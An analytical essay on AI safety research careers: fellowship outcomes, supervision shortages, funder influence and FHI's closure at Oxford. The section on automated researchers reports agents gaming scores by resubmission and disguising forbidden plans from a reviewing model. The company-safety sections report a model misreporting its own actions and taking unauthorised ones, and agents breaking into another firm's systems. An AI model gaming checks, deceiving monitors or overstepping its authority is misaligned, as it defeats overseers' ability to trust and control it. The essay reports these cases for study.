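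The Future of Life Institute, which has funded doctoral students and postdocs in AI safety since 2021, has also paused its programme. It will take no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme (*Fellowships*), and it has given no date for reopening. A doctoral student needs support for five years, and in both cases the funder's plans changed within about that time. Students who already hold an award can normally finish, but a professor can't rely on the same source to fund the next student.

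### What happens to people after a training fellowship

More is known about training fellowships, though much of it is rough. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of participants in nine programmes, including MATS, ERA in Cambridge and the governance institute GovAI. Of these participants, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 one after, so 13 must have done both.

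Clay was surprised that over 10% of alumni went on to another fellowship, and thought this inefficient. ERA stood out at 20.2%, compared with 6.9% at MATS. One commenter found the pattern reasonable, because if a fellowship provides money and a mentor during a change of career, some people will need three months and others six. The data fit both views, since a second placement could mean that someone is still learning or that they can't find a job.

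Clay estimates that about 80% of alumni now work in AI safety, the figure readers noticed most, but calls it directional. About 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Clay used AI tools to extract people's jobs and quickly judged which ones counted as AI safety, admitting to "eyeballing it a bit" when a commenter asked for the definition. The data also leaves out alumni who don't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. People who left the field have less reason to mention it, so the true share is probably lower than 80%.

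MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies, with recent rounds heavily represented. It could match 106 of the respondents to its application records. About 64% of the 106 had published something since the programme, and a third had a paper at a leading conference. Only 33–40% of those from the two most recent rounds had published, but they had had the least time to do so.

The survey's employment figures are much less useful. Across the rounds, about 95% of respondents count as working at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a leading AI company. These figures can both be true only if the categories overlap heavily. MATS's summary also gives a lower range for safety organisations, 50% to 80% or more. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, so it treats the results as an upper bound.

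Alumni also told MATS how the programme had helped them. Greater research or technical skill got 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered most, which is right if the last three are added together, although skill was the most common single answer.

It matters to a donor whether a fellowship improves a researcher's skills or only their résumé. A fellow who becomes more skilled can do research that would not otherwise have happened, while one who gains only a better résumé may just get a job that an equally good person would have taken. The fellowship can still be useful in that case, since employers who know which applicants are good make fewer hiring mistakes, but the field gains less than the fellow does.

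### Finding out what a fellowship changed

Neither Clay's data nor the MATS survey measures a fellowship's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. People selected from 2,200 applicants are able and keen to work on AI safety, and many would have entered the field anyway. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* quotes a 2025 fellow who credits the programme with a big counterfactual impact on a project. The fellow may be right, but can't have seen how the project would have gone without ERA.

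To estimate how many researchers a fellowship adds, evaluators can compare fellows with similar applicants who did not get a place. Suppose 80% of fellows work in AI safety two years later, as do 60% of applicants who narrowly missed out. In a round of 120 fellows, 96 would then work in safety, but the fellowship would account for only 24 of them, a gain of 20 percentage points. Each additional researcher would therefore cost four times as much as dividing the budget by 96 suggests.

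MATS already has most of what it would need to measure how much its fellowship helps new researchers. Its mentors rank applicants, make offers to the best and put others on a waiting list, so MATS could compare people just above and just below the cutoff for an offer. Those above it will be slightly stronger on average, which would make the fellowship look more effective than it is. Mentors could avoid this by naming a few candidates they consider equally good and choosing among them by lottery.

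The required sample sizes are manageable. MATS would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference between 80% and 70%, it would need about 290 in each group, which would take several rounds.

Comparing people just above and below the earlier cut-off, where MATS uses a score to reduce the field to 600, wouldn't reliably show the fellowship's effect. Most people just above that line don't get a place either. If passing it raised someone's chance of a place by 10 percentage points, and the fellowship raised the chance of a given outcome by 30 points, the two groups would differ by only 3 points on that outcome. Detecting that difference would take more than 4,000 people on each side, far more than apply.

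Applicants on the waiting list might join another programme. The comparison would then measure MATS against the next-best fellowship, which is useful to a donor choosing between them but would understate the value of training fellowships as a whole. Counting people in safety jobs also doesn't measure the quality of their work, so the study would need to look at what both groups went on to produce.

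The same method would have worked for the Open Phil AI Fellowship, which rejected nearly 400 applicants in 2021 alone. But the fellowship took only five to eleven people a year, so a study of all five classes could have detected only a large effect.

### Who will supervise them?

Every route depends on experienced researchers who have time to train beginners. In 2023 Cotra thought that AI safety was short of strong people at all levels, but especially of people who could mentor junior researchers. A donor who funds trainees without considering this may only increase the number of people competing for the same mentors.

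A gift of $20 million would support 68 doctoral students. At six students per professor, they would need more than eleven professors who had no other students. But professors have to find money for each new student, according to the *AMA*, and some have fewer students than they could manage. A fellowship is a cheap way to get more supervision from these professors, because the donor pays only for the student.

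Once a professor's laboratory is full, another fellowship mostly changes who pays for a student the professor would have taken anyway. A chair begins to make sense at that point. The $20 million chair has about $600,000 a year left after the professor's pay. Six students would cost $348,000, which leaves $252,000 for computing or a postdoc.

But a chair relieves the shortage slowly. If it takes 15 months to fill and each degree takes five years, the first student graduates more than six years after the gift. By the twentieth year the chair would have produced about 16 PhDs. It adds no supervision if the university gives it to a professor who was already supervising safety students. A donor who wants more supervision should ask for a new post and look for someone who enjoys teaching and has a strong publication record.

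Over a 30-year career, a professor with six students at a time would graduate about 30 people. If one in ten became a professor supervising safety research, the original post would have led to three more. This can happen quickly, since a student Maddison was supervising received a fellowship only two years after Maddison received his own. But he was already an experienced researcher in 2018, and a typical new student would take much longer.

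Training fellowships can recruit mentors whom universities can't. A researcher at a company or an institute can mentor someone for a few months without leaving their job or having a doctorate. This is probably why MATS can find 100 mentors, while no donor could add 100 professors in AI safety. But these mentors spend less time on each trainee than professors do, and may become unavailable when their own work gets busy.

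### When AI does the junior work

AI agents can now do some of the work that beginners learn from. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and vulnerability to tricks that bypass their safeguards.

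Five agents worked on each problem at once. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, looked at the score and started again, for up to 48 hours. Each problem had three to five public tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(score − original score) / (perfect score − original score),

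and took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scored zero, instead of the 33% that an ordinary average would give. This stopped agents from succeeding by improving on only one test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 human researchers were paid $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. They had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven problems, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so a team of five cost about $128 for 6.4 hours, plus the cost of the chips, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one human researcher's time.

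The contest favoured the agents. The humans had one attempt, while the agents could learn from each result and were scored on the best of roughly 150, so Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. Their other experiment is more relevant to training. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. On problems like these, the agents apparently gained nothing from starting with an experienced person's idea.

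AI agents weaken the case for paying beginners to do well-defined experiments. An agent running day and night for a year would cost about $35,000 in model fees, compared with $58,000 for a doctoral student. The human researchers in the study also had far more experience than a training fellowship provides. A student who starts in autumn 2027 and spends five years learning to propose and test methods against a benchmark may graduate with a skill that few employers need.

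However, the agents needed good tests of the behaviour they were trying to fix, and much of AI safety has no such tests. In those areas, someone has to judge whether a line of research is promising before there are results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) examined whether AI models can make this judgement. They showed models 92 pairs of research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced safety researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimated that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time.

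With 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it could be little better than guessing. The human figure also calls for caution, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which researchers felt confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before they applied these filters and let the researchers discuss their disagreements, estimated agreement was just 53%. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong doubted that either the humans or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

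Experienced people therefore seem to judge proposals better than the models did, but not reliably. If that remains true, training should give newcomers more practice in choosing problems and criticising plans. A doctorate offers years of this, at least under a professor who lets students choose. A training fellowship could offer some by having fellows defend several proposals before starting one. No study has yet compared how well the routes teach judgement, and models may improve a good deal before a student starting now graduates.

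Both of these experiments came out of Anthropic's training fellowship, where Chen and Baig were fellows working with Anthropic staff. Such a fellowship can therefore lead to substantial research. The arrangement also gives Anthropic, which sells the models, an interest in the results.

AI agents may make the shortage of supervisors worse. An experienced researcher with a few spare hours a week can now spend them directing agents instead of teaching a beginner, and will often get results sooner. But agents need supervision too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, while a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI model that reviewed their proposals. Another AI model caught these cases, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to cheat could tamper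 with the scoring itself. To recognise that, people will need to have done enough research themselves to know what an honest result looks like.

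## How free are researchers from those who pay them?

Like Chen and Baig at Anthropic, most AI safety researchers are paid by people who care what they find. A company won't welcome a paper showing that its model deceives users, and a foundation won't welcome one showing that a method it has spent millions on doesn't work.

A researcher with an unwelcome finding may want the freedom to publish it, criticise the funder or employer openly, and keep the job afterwards. Researchers can easily have one of these freedoms without the others. The table shows the usual position, though contracts and national laws vary considerably.

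| Position | Publishing an unwelcome finding | Criticising the funder or employer | Keeping the job afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor | Free, unless a research contract says otherwise | Free, but may cost future grants | Very secure |
| Untenured professor | Free, with the same exception | Free on paper, risky before the tenure vote | Secure only until that vote |
| PhD fellow | Usually needs the supervisor's support | Free on paper, but may cost references and later jobs | Depends on the supervisor and the funding left |
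| Non-profit employee | Director decides | Director decides, and the whole institute may pay for it | Lasts as long as the institute's money |
| Company employee | Company decides | Some companies allow it, within confidentiality rules | Weak in the US, where most employers can dismiss staff at will |
| Civil servant | Institute decides, sometimes with ministers | Very limited in public | Fairly secure, but the work itself can change |

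### What tenure protects

American universities mostly follow principles that the American Association of University Professors agreed with an association of colleges in 1940. These give professors full freedom in research and publication, and let a university dismiss a tenured professor only for adequate cause or in a genuine financial emergency. A tenured professor can therefore publish a paper that embarrasses a donor and repeat the criticism in a newspaper without losing their salary. Britain abolished tenure for new academics in the late 1980s, but its universities must by law let academics voice unpopular opinions without risking their jobs.

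Tenure protects an AI safety professor's salary but not the research funding the professor usually also needs. Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley receives about $863,000 a year for computing from a single foundation. If a funder didn't renew a grant like that, a tenured professor would keep the job but have to give up many experiments. The funder wouldn't have to give a reason, and the professor could rarely prove that criticizing the funder had influenced the decision. Government grants carry a similar risk from politics. Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump's cuts to research funding might affect important AI work at universities.

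Professors also need a company's help to study its unreleased models, or how a model changed during training. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, a 2025 paper, notes that outsiders can't replicate companies' findings. A professor who offends a company may lose this access.

Tenure doesn't protect a professor's students, who will soon need jobs. Most AI researchers work in industry, so a professor who publicly criticizes a company may hurt the job prospects of the student who ran the experiments. The student may ask for a softer conclusion or choose another topic. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and doing so would be hard because the evidence would be papers that were never written.

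An untenured professor has the same right to publish but still faces the tenure vote. The university asks outside experts for letters, considers the professor's grants, and can refuse tenure without proving misconduct. In a field with a few large funders, it would be natural to wait until after the vote to criticise one of them.

A doctoral student with a personal fellowship is in some ways freer than one paid from a supervisor's company grant, because the supervisor's sponsor does not control the stipend. But the student still needs a reference from the supervisor.

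### Counting company money in universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) contains the best-known count of professors with ties to technology companies. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which the tobacco industry secretly looked for scientists who might testify against limits on smoking. Abdalla and Abdalla listed the 267 tenured and tenure-track research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and searched their websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A broader count added professors who had received company funding as students or worked for one of the companies, even as an intern.

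The paper's percentages leave out the many professors who published too little to classify. The table therefore adds the lowest and highest possible figures, calculated as if none or all of those professors had ties.

| Group | Direct company funding, where known | Possible range | Any financial tie, where known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science professors | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29–73% | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47–91% |
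| Professors working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36–74% | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56–93% |
| Professors with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39–71% | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65–98% |

The 97% figure attracts the most attention, but it covers 33 people and counts a summer internship the same as a million-dollar grant. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general. This suggests that companies funded AI research widely, and there is no sign in the figures that companies singled out people who might criticise them.

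A more basic objection is that the study never compares the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) defines a conflict of interest as a special interest that tends to make someone's judgement less reliable, and points out that having one doesn't mean acting on it. Abdalla and Abdalla accept much of this, saying that they can't prove companies intend to influence academics, that four elite universities don't represent all universities, and that the comparison with tobacco is imperfect. They used the comparison partly because early readers thought peer review was enough protection, and engaged more critically once the comparison had put them off industry money.

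The history of tobacco research shows how a funder can bias a field without altering anyone's results. By 1986 the industry's research council had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the lawyers who often controlled the funding refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. Each paper could be honest while the collection left out the most important question. An AI company could bias safety research in a similar way by funding work on making models refuse harmful requests but never work on whether it should build the next model.

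More recent studies count papers instead of people. For *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch and Ruas searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are far below 52% because a professor who once won a Google award may write dozens of papers without company money. They are also a lower bound, since not everyone acknowledges funding.

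Disclosures may miss many industry ties, judging by a neighbouring field. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Of these, 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that fell under the journals' disclosure rules, but readers could identify a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. Public records showed only 14% of the years of company funding listed on academic editors' CVs.

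That study also found that papers about people sharing misinformation had company ties more often than the average paper, while papers about how the platforms themselves work had them less often. This could be because companies prefer research that blames users, or because researchers who study platforms critically don't want company money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't claim to have shown the cause.

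No similar count appears to exist for AI safety research, whose authors overlap only partly with those who write on AI ethics. Such a count would need to include professors' own businesses. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent proposal for AI policy had company affiliations that the proposal didn't disclose. The five included co-founders of several AI companies. Even with tenure, such a professor has a fortune that may depend on how governments regulate AI.

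### What a donor can write into a gift

A gift agreement is the contract between a donor and a university. The donor can normally set a chair's field and name, the payment dates and the reports the university must send each year. The agreement can also settle what happens if the field disappears or the university spends the money on something else. It normally can't let the donor choose or dismiss the professor, or approve papers before publication. American tax law reinforces these limits, because donors can deduct a gift only if they have given up control of the money.

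Universities don't always keep donors out of academic appointments. In 1995 Yale returned $20 million to Lee Bass, who had asked for a say in appointing the professors the money would pay for. But in 2018 George Mason University in Virginia released old agreements that had given donors, including the Charles Koch Foundation, a part in choosing and reviewing some professors. Its president admitted that the agreements fell short of proper academic independence. Outsiders can't check private terms, so a donor who wants people to trust a chair's holder has a good reason to publish them.

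A research contract gives the sponsor more control. The sponsor can specify the work, and often gets a month or two before publication to read a paper, remove confidential information or apply for a patent. Most research universities refuse to let a sponsor veto publication, but a professor who uses a company's private data may have agreed to conditions that amount to a veto.

A donor can also apply pressure without a clause in the agreement, by withholding the next gift. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, Imperial Tobacco stopped funding an annual conference at Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. An endowed chair is well protected against this because the university already has the money. Under an ordinary agreement, Google can't take back its half of the Hinton Chair if the holder criticizes the company. But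 the university may still hope that Google will fund a second chair.

### Institutes with one main funder

Institutes that nobody owns have no product to defend, and most publish freely. But criticising the main funder puts everyone's salary at risk, so a director may quietly ask an employee to leave something out, or the employee may do so unasked to protect colleagues.

The risk depends on how much of the income comes from one place. If an institute has reserves worth R months of its full spending, and a funder that provides a share s of its income leaves, the institute can carry on unchanged for

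R / s

months. With six months of reserves, an institute that gets 30% from the funder has 20 months to find new money. One that gets 70% has less than nine, and one with a single funder, like Resolution, has only the six.

Few institutes publish these shares in a comparable form, but Coefficient Giving dominates the field as a whole. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists 226 of its grants in 2025. An employee who leaves an institute after a quarrel with Coefficient Giving is therefore quite likely to apply to another institute it supports. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, also from the forum, calls a dominant funder a single point of failure and argues that several large funders would attract better people than one with a party line.

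There is no public evidence that Coefficient Giving has punished anyone for a finding. The findings most at risk are probably those that suggest the danger from AI is small, rather than those about the funder. Foundations give to AI safety because they think the danger is serious, so an institute whose research kept suggesting otherwise would struggle to raise money from any of them. A university department could survive that conclusion much more easily, because it teaches students and draws money from many subjects.

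Some institutes have rules to keep company money out. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, takes no funding from AI companies and no longer accepts donations from employees of the leading ones. An earlier policy, described in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, allowed gifts from individual employees within limits. METR does use large amounts of free model access from the companies, which its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has listed among its conflicting incentives.

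Control of access can matter more than money. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood examine internal records. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI later ran a pilot that placed researchers from both groups inside the company, and that METR said OpenAI redacted some of what it could report. Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access much like an employee's, but told its own employees not to share the designs of its models. METR can therefore criticise either company and keep its staff afterwards, but it cannot publish everything it sees.

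Other institutes do accept money or products from companies. The *Financial Transparency* page of MATS, a training programme, lists access to OpenAI products worth $120,000 in 2026, a small amount for an organisation of its size. Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants and donations, according to its *Support us* page, but it also has contracts with companies such as Google and with government agencies. It built a leading mathematics test for AI models with OpenAI. Epoch later acknowledged that its contract had stopped it from revealing OpenAI's role until OpenAI announced a model that did well on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying.

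### Safety teams inside companies

Company safety staff have the least independence, but they can influence a model before anyone outside the company has seen it. There are examples at OpenAI of both the limited independence and the early influence.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got anywhere near that. Managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever defined the 20%, so OpenAI could in theory have provided 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The team did publish research on using a weaker model to control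 a stronger one. In May 2024 both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members elsewhere.

Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Many former colleagues couldn't safely have written that, because OpenAI's exit papers allowed it to take back departing employees' vested shares if they criticised the company or even mentioned the clause. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing its papers. A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked for a right to criticise their employers without retaliation, as Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reported.

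Just over two years later, OpenAI decided on safety grounds not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported the decision on 28 September, ahead of a release planned for October. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. It also took actions users hadn't authorised. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing long tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up something it could have sold.

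A university researcher might have found the same faults, but only after the release, and couldn't have cancelled it. For someone who wants to affect particular models, this is a strong argument for working at a company. But it doesn't prove that the safety staff could have prevailed if management had disagreed. OpenAI's agents had spent the summer breaking into other organisations' systems, and with so many people watching, a bad release would have been very damaging, so management may have had its own reasons to cancel. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The best test of a safety team's influence would be whether the company acts on an objection that is expensive to accept and unknown to anyone outside, but outsiders rarely hear of such cases.

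OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, within about a week of shelving the model. They had been openly critical while working there. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so.

OpenAI and the three employees it fired give different accounts of the dismissals. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. Balesni and Korbak say managers objected to how they had dealt with outside safety organisations. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's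 email, through access she had once needed for work and had been unable to get removed. All three say they never received a written explanation. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspected a leak about the design of its models, and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. But a professor would rarely need permission to share results with METR, while a company employee can lose their job for the same conversation, even if the employer is acting in good faith. The three also warned that colleagues would now be afraid to speak. A company with real secrets has to restrict some conversations, and employees can't always know in advance which ones.

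Shares give company researchers another reason not to criticise their employer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, warning that AI could kill everyone, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, its main rival, though a warning about the whole industry would hardly help those. Most employees stay long enough to collect their shares, and then lose money if their criticism succeeds.

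Perhaps for this reason, much of the criticism from company researchers comes when they resign. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes two such resignations in one week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions, and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with an essay in the *New York Times* criticising its plans for advertising. Resigning draws attention to the criticism, but it also ends any influence the critic had inside the company.

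Companies can withdraw the promises that attract safety researchers. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but rolled this back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A researcher who joined because of that promise had no way to enforce it.

### Government institutes

A government institute sells nothing and has no donors to please, and its staff are hard to dismiss for an unwelcome result. But ministers decide the institute's purpose. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. Technical work on dangerous models largely continued, but a researcher hired to study discrimination by AI systems would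 have had to change subject or leave.

The change was sharper in the United States, where the Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Three months before the renaming, *Wired* reported that the institute's parent agency had sent its outside research partners new instructions that dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness. Those partners included university researchers, so a political decision about one institute also affected academics who worked with it.

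Civil servants have little freedom to object. In Britain, they must serve whichever government is in power and can't campaign against its policies. They can raise concerns internally, and the law protects those who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, but it doesn't protect disagreement about research priorities. Like company staff, they can resign and then speak, though they have less equity at stake.

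UK AISI also has ties to the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project pays for other people's research, not the testers' salaries. But an institute that published a damaging report would have to ask the same company for access to its next model.

### A fellowship that discourages company jobs

The Future of Life Institute has tried to protect young researchers from companies by giving them a financial reason not to join one. Its Vitalik Buterin fellowships, named after a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, support research on preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page lists tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities, and a $10,000 fund for travel, computing and other research costs. Oregon State University's *AI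 Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* describes the stipend as "up to" $40,000. The institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page lists $80,000 a year and the same research fund for postdoctoral fellows.

Both kinds of fellow must confirm a pledge that applies if, within two years of finishing the fellowship, they take a job at a company that is racing to build AI at or above human level and isn't pushing for strong, binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and the pledge covers jobs on their safety teams. The fellow promises to donate "half of my gross compensation each month", including half of any bonuses and stock options, to a charity that the fellow and the institute both accept.

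Under the pledge, a researcher earning $335,000 at a company would keep $167,500 before tax, almost exactly what a new assistant professor earns with full summer pay. After 15 months in the job, the fellow would have given away more than five years of stipend. The pledge covers only jobs taken before a deadline, but it sets no end date for the donations. Read literally, it requires a fellow who joins OpenAI after 23 months to donate half their pay for as long as they work there, while a fellow who joins two months later owes nothing.

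The institute says it wants a research community free from financial conflicts of interest, and the pledge addresses a real one. A student who hopes to work at OpenAI in two years has a reason to go easy on OpenAI now, and the supervisor's tenure doesn't remove that reason. The pledge weakens it by halving the reward for taking the job. A donor who pays for independent researchers may also fairly object to training staff for companies that can easily afford to train their own. Fellows know the condition before they accept, and can still take a job at one of these companies if they think it important enough.

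But the pledge makes fellows freer from companies by giving the funder's opinions more weight. Fellows must confirm that they know the institute thinks joining such a company does harm. They don't have to agree, but they accept financial terms based on that view, which is disputed. If safety staff helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, a rule that discourages good people from joining them could make the next model more dangerous. The condition about regulation also makes a student's later income depend on the employer's politics, since the pledge would not cover a company that campaigned for binding rules. Some able students will apply elsewhere, and those with family money can accept the terms more easily than those with debts.

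The pledge doesn't restrict what fellows may publish, and they can criticise the institute as freely as any other student. The published wording sets no penalty for breaking the pledge, so it may work mainly by attracting people who didn't want a company job. A narrower term could address the conflict more directly, such as one requiring fellows to disclose job talks with any company whose models they are studying. Fellows would then be free to choose their employer, but companies could still hire the people the institute had paid to train.

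## Can a safety group last inside a university, or does it do better outside?

A fellow who wants to avoid the pledge's cost needs somewhere other than a leading AI company to work, ideally a place that will still exist in ten years. A university can long outlast the groups inside it. Oxford is centuries older than any safety institute, but two of its institutes in or near this field closed within sixteen months of each other. One was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which had employed some of the first academics to study risks from advanced AI.

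### Nineteen years at Oxford

FHI began in 2005 as a three-year project. That year James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for Nick Bostrom to hire a few people. In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, according to the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Sandberg (2024), who was one of the three.

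In its early years, FHI had to satisfy ordinary academic demands. Academics from the faculty sat on its appointment panels, and its researchers took on less relevant projects to bring in money, as Bostrom complained in the 2011 exchange. They studied the ethics of human enhancement for the European Union and, later, the risks of faulty catastrophe models for the insurer Amlin. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters. These demands frustrated its staff, but they probably made FHI easy for a philosophy faculty to understand.

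That changed as richer donors arrived. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of AI far more capable than people, became a bestseller. Open Philanthropy then gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times what FHI's main funders had given in its first decade, and Sandberg writes that the donation behind it was the largest in the faculty's history at the time. Just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors.

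Open Philanthropy gave FHI the £13.3 million to spend rather than to hold as an endowment, but FHI never spent a large part of it. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new appointments and, from 2020, its freeze on hiring and fundraising. If each of FHI's 40 employees cost £80,000 a year, the grant would have paid for all of them for about four years.

One modest grant also took 308 emails to reach FHI's account within the faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. At five minutes per email, that is more than 25 hours of work. FHI's administrators jokingly called this amount of effort "one Oxford". FHI's Jan Kulveit wanted to extend a COVID-19 forecasting project to the whole world, and a donor offered to fund it. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion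 never happened, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

FHI's own employment policy also meant that few people stayed. It offered contracts of two or three years because, in Sandberg's words, firing people at Oxford is "basically impossible". He estimates that FHI offered an extension to about 30% of its hires. That is slightly lower than Carl Shulman's 2011 guess of one strong researcher from every two or three hires. If a two-year postdoc cost $200,000, as Shulman assumed, FHI would have spent about $670,000 on appointments for each person it wanted to keep, although the others also did research.

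Sandberg thinks the short contracts favoured people who loved the work over careerists. The contracts probably also put off experienced academics with children or permanent posts elsewhere, who may love the work just as much.

### Oxford's side

Sandberg describes FHI's last years as a gradual suffocation by bureaucracy, but he accepts that FHI was partly to blame. It didn't put enough effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty, and it several times misjudged how other parts of the university would react to its messages. It also outgrew its informal way of working and never fully replaced it.

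Ough lists more of Oxford's complaints. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. They bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty paid the monthly charges. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who later helped start CSER at Cambridge, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

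Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's programme for young researchers, criticised Bostrom himself when he resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty, which Bostrom thinks set FHI back by about a year. FHI had also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff say was poorly received.

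Tidier paperwork might not have been enough, because FHI and the faculty wanted different things. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. By the end, FHI had outgrown the faculty, and most of its researchers weren't philosophers. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to appoint a senior person from outside philosophy.

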